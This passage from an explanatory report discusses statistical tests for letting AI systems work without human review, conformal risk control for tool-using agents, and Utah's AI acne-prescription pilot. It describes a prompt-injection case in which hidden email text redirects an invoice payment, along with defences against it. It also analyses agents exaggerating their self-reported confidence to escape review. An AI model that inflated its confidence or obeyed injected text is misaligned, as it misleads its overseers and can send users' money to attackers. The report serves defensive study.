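| Chosen by the procedure | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Chosen by the procedure | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Chosen by the procedure | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 in a row | none | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | none | 76.90% | 5.72% |
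| Three scores of 1.00 in a row | none | 1.30% | 0% |

Average coverage rose from 2.50% to 24.17% because the procedure approved the same rule more often, not because the workflow improved. It approved the rule in 3 of the 30 repetitions with 1,000 judgments and in 29 with 5,000. The rule releases the first answer with a perfect score within ten attempts, which covers 25% of the test questions, so the averages are 3/30 and 29/30 of 25%. The error rate of 1.20% comes from three wrong answers among those 250 questions. Taken alone, that record gives an upper bound of about 3.1%, which is still within the tolerance.

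Most of the judgments went to rules that failed. Answers reach a perfect score much less often than they reach 0.90 or 0.95, so based on the pass rates on the test questions, at most about 13% of the judgments concerned the rule that was approved. If the company had known in advance which rule to test, and that rule's true error rate was 1.2%, 150 judgments of its answers would have been enough about 89% of the time. A company with a strong favourite should therefore keep its list of candidate rules short.

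The comparison with the simple rules is less decisive than it looks in the table. None of those rules releases the first perfect score. A manager who guessed that rule would have released the same 25% without a pilot, but with no evidence that doing so was safe. Also, 5.72% of 769 answers is within sampling error of 5%.

The "expert judgments" in this study came from the benchmark's own answers, a corrected grading program, and a review of the sources done with an AI coding assistant. The researchers removed 377 questions whose correct answers they could not determine. A real office would receive such questions too, and its experts might disagree about them.

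Rules with error rates close to the tolerance need far more judgments. In a simulation with a tolerance of 10%, a workflow 5 percentage points below the tolerance needed 600 judgments to reliably reach its automation target, while one 1 point below needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no procedure can avoid this growth, because logs of the AI's work record how often answers pass the verifier but not whether an expert would accept them. On the difficult questions, 800 judgments were too few to approve any rule at a tolerance of 5%, although the strictest rule had an error rate of 1.48%. At a tolerance of 10%, the procedure approved that rule in 22 of 30 repetitions.

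### Checking until the test passes

A manager whose rule narrowly fails will want to collect more judgments and test again. Cho and Sun's guarantee does not cover this, because it assumes the number of judgments is fixed in advance. In the earlier accident test example, extending the test once raised the chance of a wrong pass from 9.9% to 14.5%. If the manager kept testing forever, a rule with an error rate exactly at the tolerance would eventually pass an ordinary test by luck.

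A test that is valid at any time avoids this problem. For a tolerance of 5%, the manager starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 = 1.042 for each correct answer and by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for each error. If the true error rate is 5% or higher, the score does not rise on average, so by Ville's inequality, which Bengio and colleagues also used, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The manager may check the score after every answer and lift the constraint when it reaches 20. Without an error, this takes 73 correct answers, compared with 59 in a test of fixed length, and each error adds about 39 to the number of correct answers needed.

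Staff can use the same method to decide when to bring back human review. Cho and Sun's rule stays fixed once it is in use, and its guarantee holds only while the generator, the verifier and the kind of task stay the same. Samani and Atkeson recommend checking a random sample of outputs even after a good record, since a decline would go unnoticed without checks, and estimating reliability again after every model update. Staff can turn such a sample into an alarm by multiplying a second score by 4 for each error and by 0.84 for each correct answer, and restoring full review when the score reaches 20. While the error rate stays at or below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the system runs. If the rate jumps to 20%, the alarm goes off after roughly 25 audited answers, or 250 released ones if staff audit one in ten.

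### Whole runs of a tool-using agent

An agent that retrieves documents and calls tools can make mistakes that its final answer does not reveal. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore tests the whole run, from the request through every retrieval and tool call to the answer. The risk of accepting a bad run is the risk that its final answer is visibly wrong plus the risk that the answer looks right but an earlier step failed. Testing only final answers limits only the first of these risks.

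ToolChain-CRC gives each step j a risk score S_j between 0 and 1 and combines them into

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 give a total of 0.32, although none of them looks alarming alone. The agent continues if the total is below a threshold and otherwise abstains, retrieves again or asks a person. To set the threshold, the method uses conformal risk control, which adds one imaginary failure to the record. It picks the highest threshold for which

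(accepted failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ d,

where n is the number of past runs. With 499 past runs and a tolerance of 8%, it may accept up to 39 failures. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, but new runs have to resemble the past ones. This limits the risk averaged over possible sets of past runs, so it has no δ and is a weaker promise than an upper confidence bound.

When tools or requests change, the method gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones and adds a margin for the remaining difference. That margin requires an estimate of how fast risk grows as runs become less familiar. In one test, the margin's median was 0.675, more than eight times the tolerance, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The agent still kept the measured risk to 0.3% by intervening in 98% of tasks. ToolChain-CRC also includes an alarm, based on Ville's inequality, that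 can stop a run before the final answer. The alarm requires a record of which steps have failed, but a running agent has only its risk scores until someone audits the steps.

In the paper's live test, an agent answered questions from public text passages and used a simple counting tool, without a commercial language model. The researchers then made retrieval and tool use harder. Calibrating on final answers alone gave a risk of 35.5%, against a tolerance of 8%, while ToolChain-CRC had a risk of 5.5% and intervened in 86.4% of tasks. A version that scored the whole run but did not adjust for drift had a risk of 22.9%, so scoring the whole run was not enough to keep risk within the tolerance.

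The paper defines the 5.5% risk as the share of all tasks that the agent both completed and got wrong. ToolChain-CRC let only 13.6% of tasks through, so the agent must have got about 40% of those wrong. Cho and Sun's tolerance applies to the share of released answers that are wrong, and by that standard the agent would have missed its target by a wide margin. A company should check which of the two shares a certificate refers to before relying on it.

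### Rare fields in a tool call

Even a single tool call can be too large a unit for measuring risk. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, and hidden text in an email changes the account number. The amount, date and message are all correct, but the money goes to a thief. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) shows how averages hide such errors. In its data, about 12% of fields were targets, such as recipients and accounts. A 1% limit on compromised fields overall would therefore allow up to about 8% of targets (1%/0.12) to be compromised, if every compromised field were a target. On one benchmark, a method with a 10% limit on the average compromise rate had an overall rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

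The remedy sorts fields by role, such as target, credential, command or message content, and gives each role its own tolerance and threshold. A score measures how much more a field resembles untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. If the score exceeds the role's threshold, the system restores a trusted value or blocks the field.

Each role then needs enough data of its own. The imaginary failure alone contributes 1/(n + 1), so a tolerance of 1% requires at least 99 examples. A 1% bound at 95% confidence requires roughly 300, but there were only about 91 credential fields across all six language models tested. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pool receives a certificate, but errors in credentials can again go unnoticed among the more common fields, although on a smaller scale than before.

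Rahman and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on recorded runs and tested them under eight changed conditions, with new attacks or different models. Using a separate threshold for each role kept target violations within a 2% limit in every case, while simplified versions of two existing defences did so in 61% and 48% of cases. Fixed thresholds for each role did equally well without conformal calibration, so most of the gain came from separating the roles. However, the method interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields, and an estimated 25.2% of tasks succeeded, compared with 35.1% without any defence. When attackers avoided copying their text word for word, recalibration kept violations near zero only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields.

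The certified rate also depends on how common attacks are, because it counts fields that nobody attacked. If attackers reach one target field in a hundred, a 1% limit is satisfied even when every attack succeeds. Rahman and colleagues offer a second certificate that covers only attacked fields, which is more useful when attacks are rare. Neither certificate limits the risk for a whole task, which grows with the number of fields.

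### Agents that report their own confidence

Some systems let the agent's stated confidence decide whether a person reviews its work. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse what happens when training rewards the agent both for accurate confidence and for acting without approval. If the true chance of success is p and the agent reports r, its payoff is

−w_C (r − p)² + w_A · R, with the second term only if r reaches the threshold.

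R is the reward for the task, and the weights w_C and w_A set how much accuracy and autonomy count. Exaggerating just enough to reach the threshold r_min benefits the agent if w_A R > w_C (r_min − p)². If r_min is 0.9 and the true chance p is 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.04 w_C, so even a small reward for autonomy is enough. The agent doesn't have to scheme for this to happen, because training that favours high payoffs can also push its reports toward exaggeration.

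The three goals in the paper's title are choosing the most useful action, reporting confidence accurately and acting without approval. An agent cannot fully achieve all three if some of its best actions have a true chance of success below the threshold. It can ask permission for those actions, exaggerate its confidence, or choose easier and less useful ones. An experiment with 540 configurations supported all five of the paper's predictions.

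The number of outcomes needed to catch the exaggeration grows with the inverse square of the gap. By the paper's formula, detecting a gap of 20 percentage points with 5% error rates takes about 150 outcomes, while detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 2,400.

A designer who knows the incentives can raise the threshold to compensate. Suppose only tasks with a true chance of at least 0.8 should go ahead, and w_A R/w_C is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent gains from exaggerating only on tasks at or above 0.8, so the right tasks pass even though some reports are false. If the ratio is above 0.04, even a threshold of 1 lets through some tasks below 0.8. Lovén and colleagues prefer two other remedies. One forces the agent to hand over every task below the threshold, which has to be enforced somehow. The other takes the confidence estimate from a separate critic that gets no reward for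 autonomy, but the critic has to know as much about the task as the agent does.

Cho and Sun's test offers a third protection because it compares scores with expert judgments instead of assuming the scores are accurate. Inflated scores produce errors in the pilot, so the rule fails the test. This protection ends if developers continue after the pilot to train the system to pass the verifier.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

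In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne medicine. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month, though KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample. The system can choose only from eight creams and gels, and according to KDXU, it refers patients to a physician when its confidence is too low.

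If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate could still be as high as 3.0% at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without an error, the upper bound would be 0.6%. A bound of 3% may be acceptable when the most likely side effects are dry or peeling skin, but it would not be for a dangerous drug.

None of these accounts gives a statistical basis for the stages. They state how many patients each stage covers, but no risk tolerance, confidence level or number of errors that would delay the next stage. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the company must report harmful events within 24 hours and must also report how often physicians agree with the system, so the state will have the data for a statistical test. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser also cites more than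 10,000 cases tested beforehand. Those cases could justify a shorter trial if they resemble those of the Utah patients and someone independent judged the results.

An error-free record is unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with physicians just over 96% of the time in the company's internal tests. At 96%, physicians would disagree with about 20 of the first 500 prescriptions, which would put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at 5.8%. Many disagreements are harmless, since physicians also disagree with each other. The state would therefore need to define a serious error before it could use the count to make a decision.

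Utah's earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, used larger stages. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* lists the stages as 250 patients with real-time review and 1,000 with review afterwards. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Counting by class prevents safe renewals of a common drug from hiding errors with a rare one, the problem that Rahman and colleagues found in tool calls. If Nolla's first 100 patients were spread evenly over eight medicines, each medicine would have only 12 or 13 cases, and 12 cases without an error leave an upper bound of 22% on the error rate.

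The consumer group Public Citizen objects, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), that such pilots replace continuous human review with occasional review. This matters more when the sample reviewed is small. If the system wrote 200 prescriptions in a month and physicians checked 20, then with a 2% rate of serious errors, the sample would contain none of them 67% of the time. Patients' complaints and reports of harm might reveal the problem sooner. Utah removed two drugs from the renewal pilot's list after criticism, including a protest from its medical licensing board. The state can therefore restore a constraint, but the published stages do not specify what result would require it to do so.
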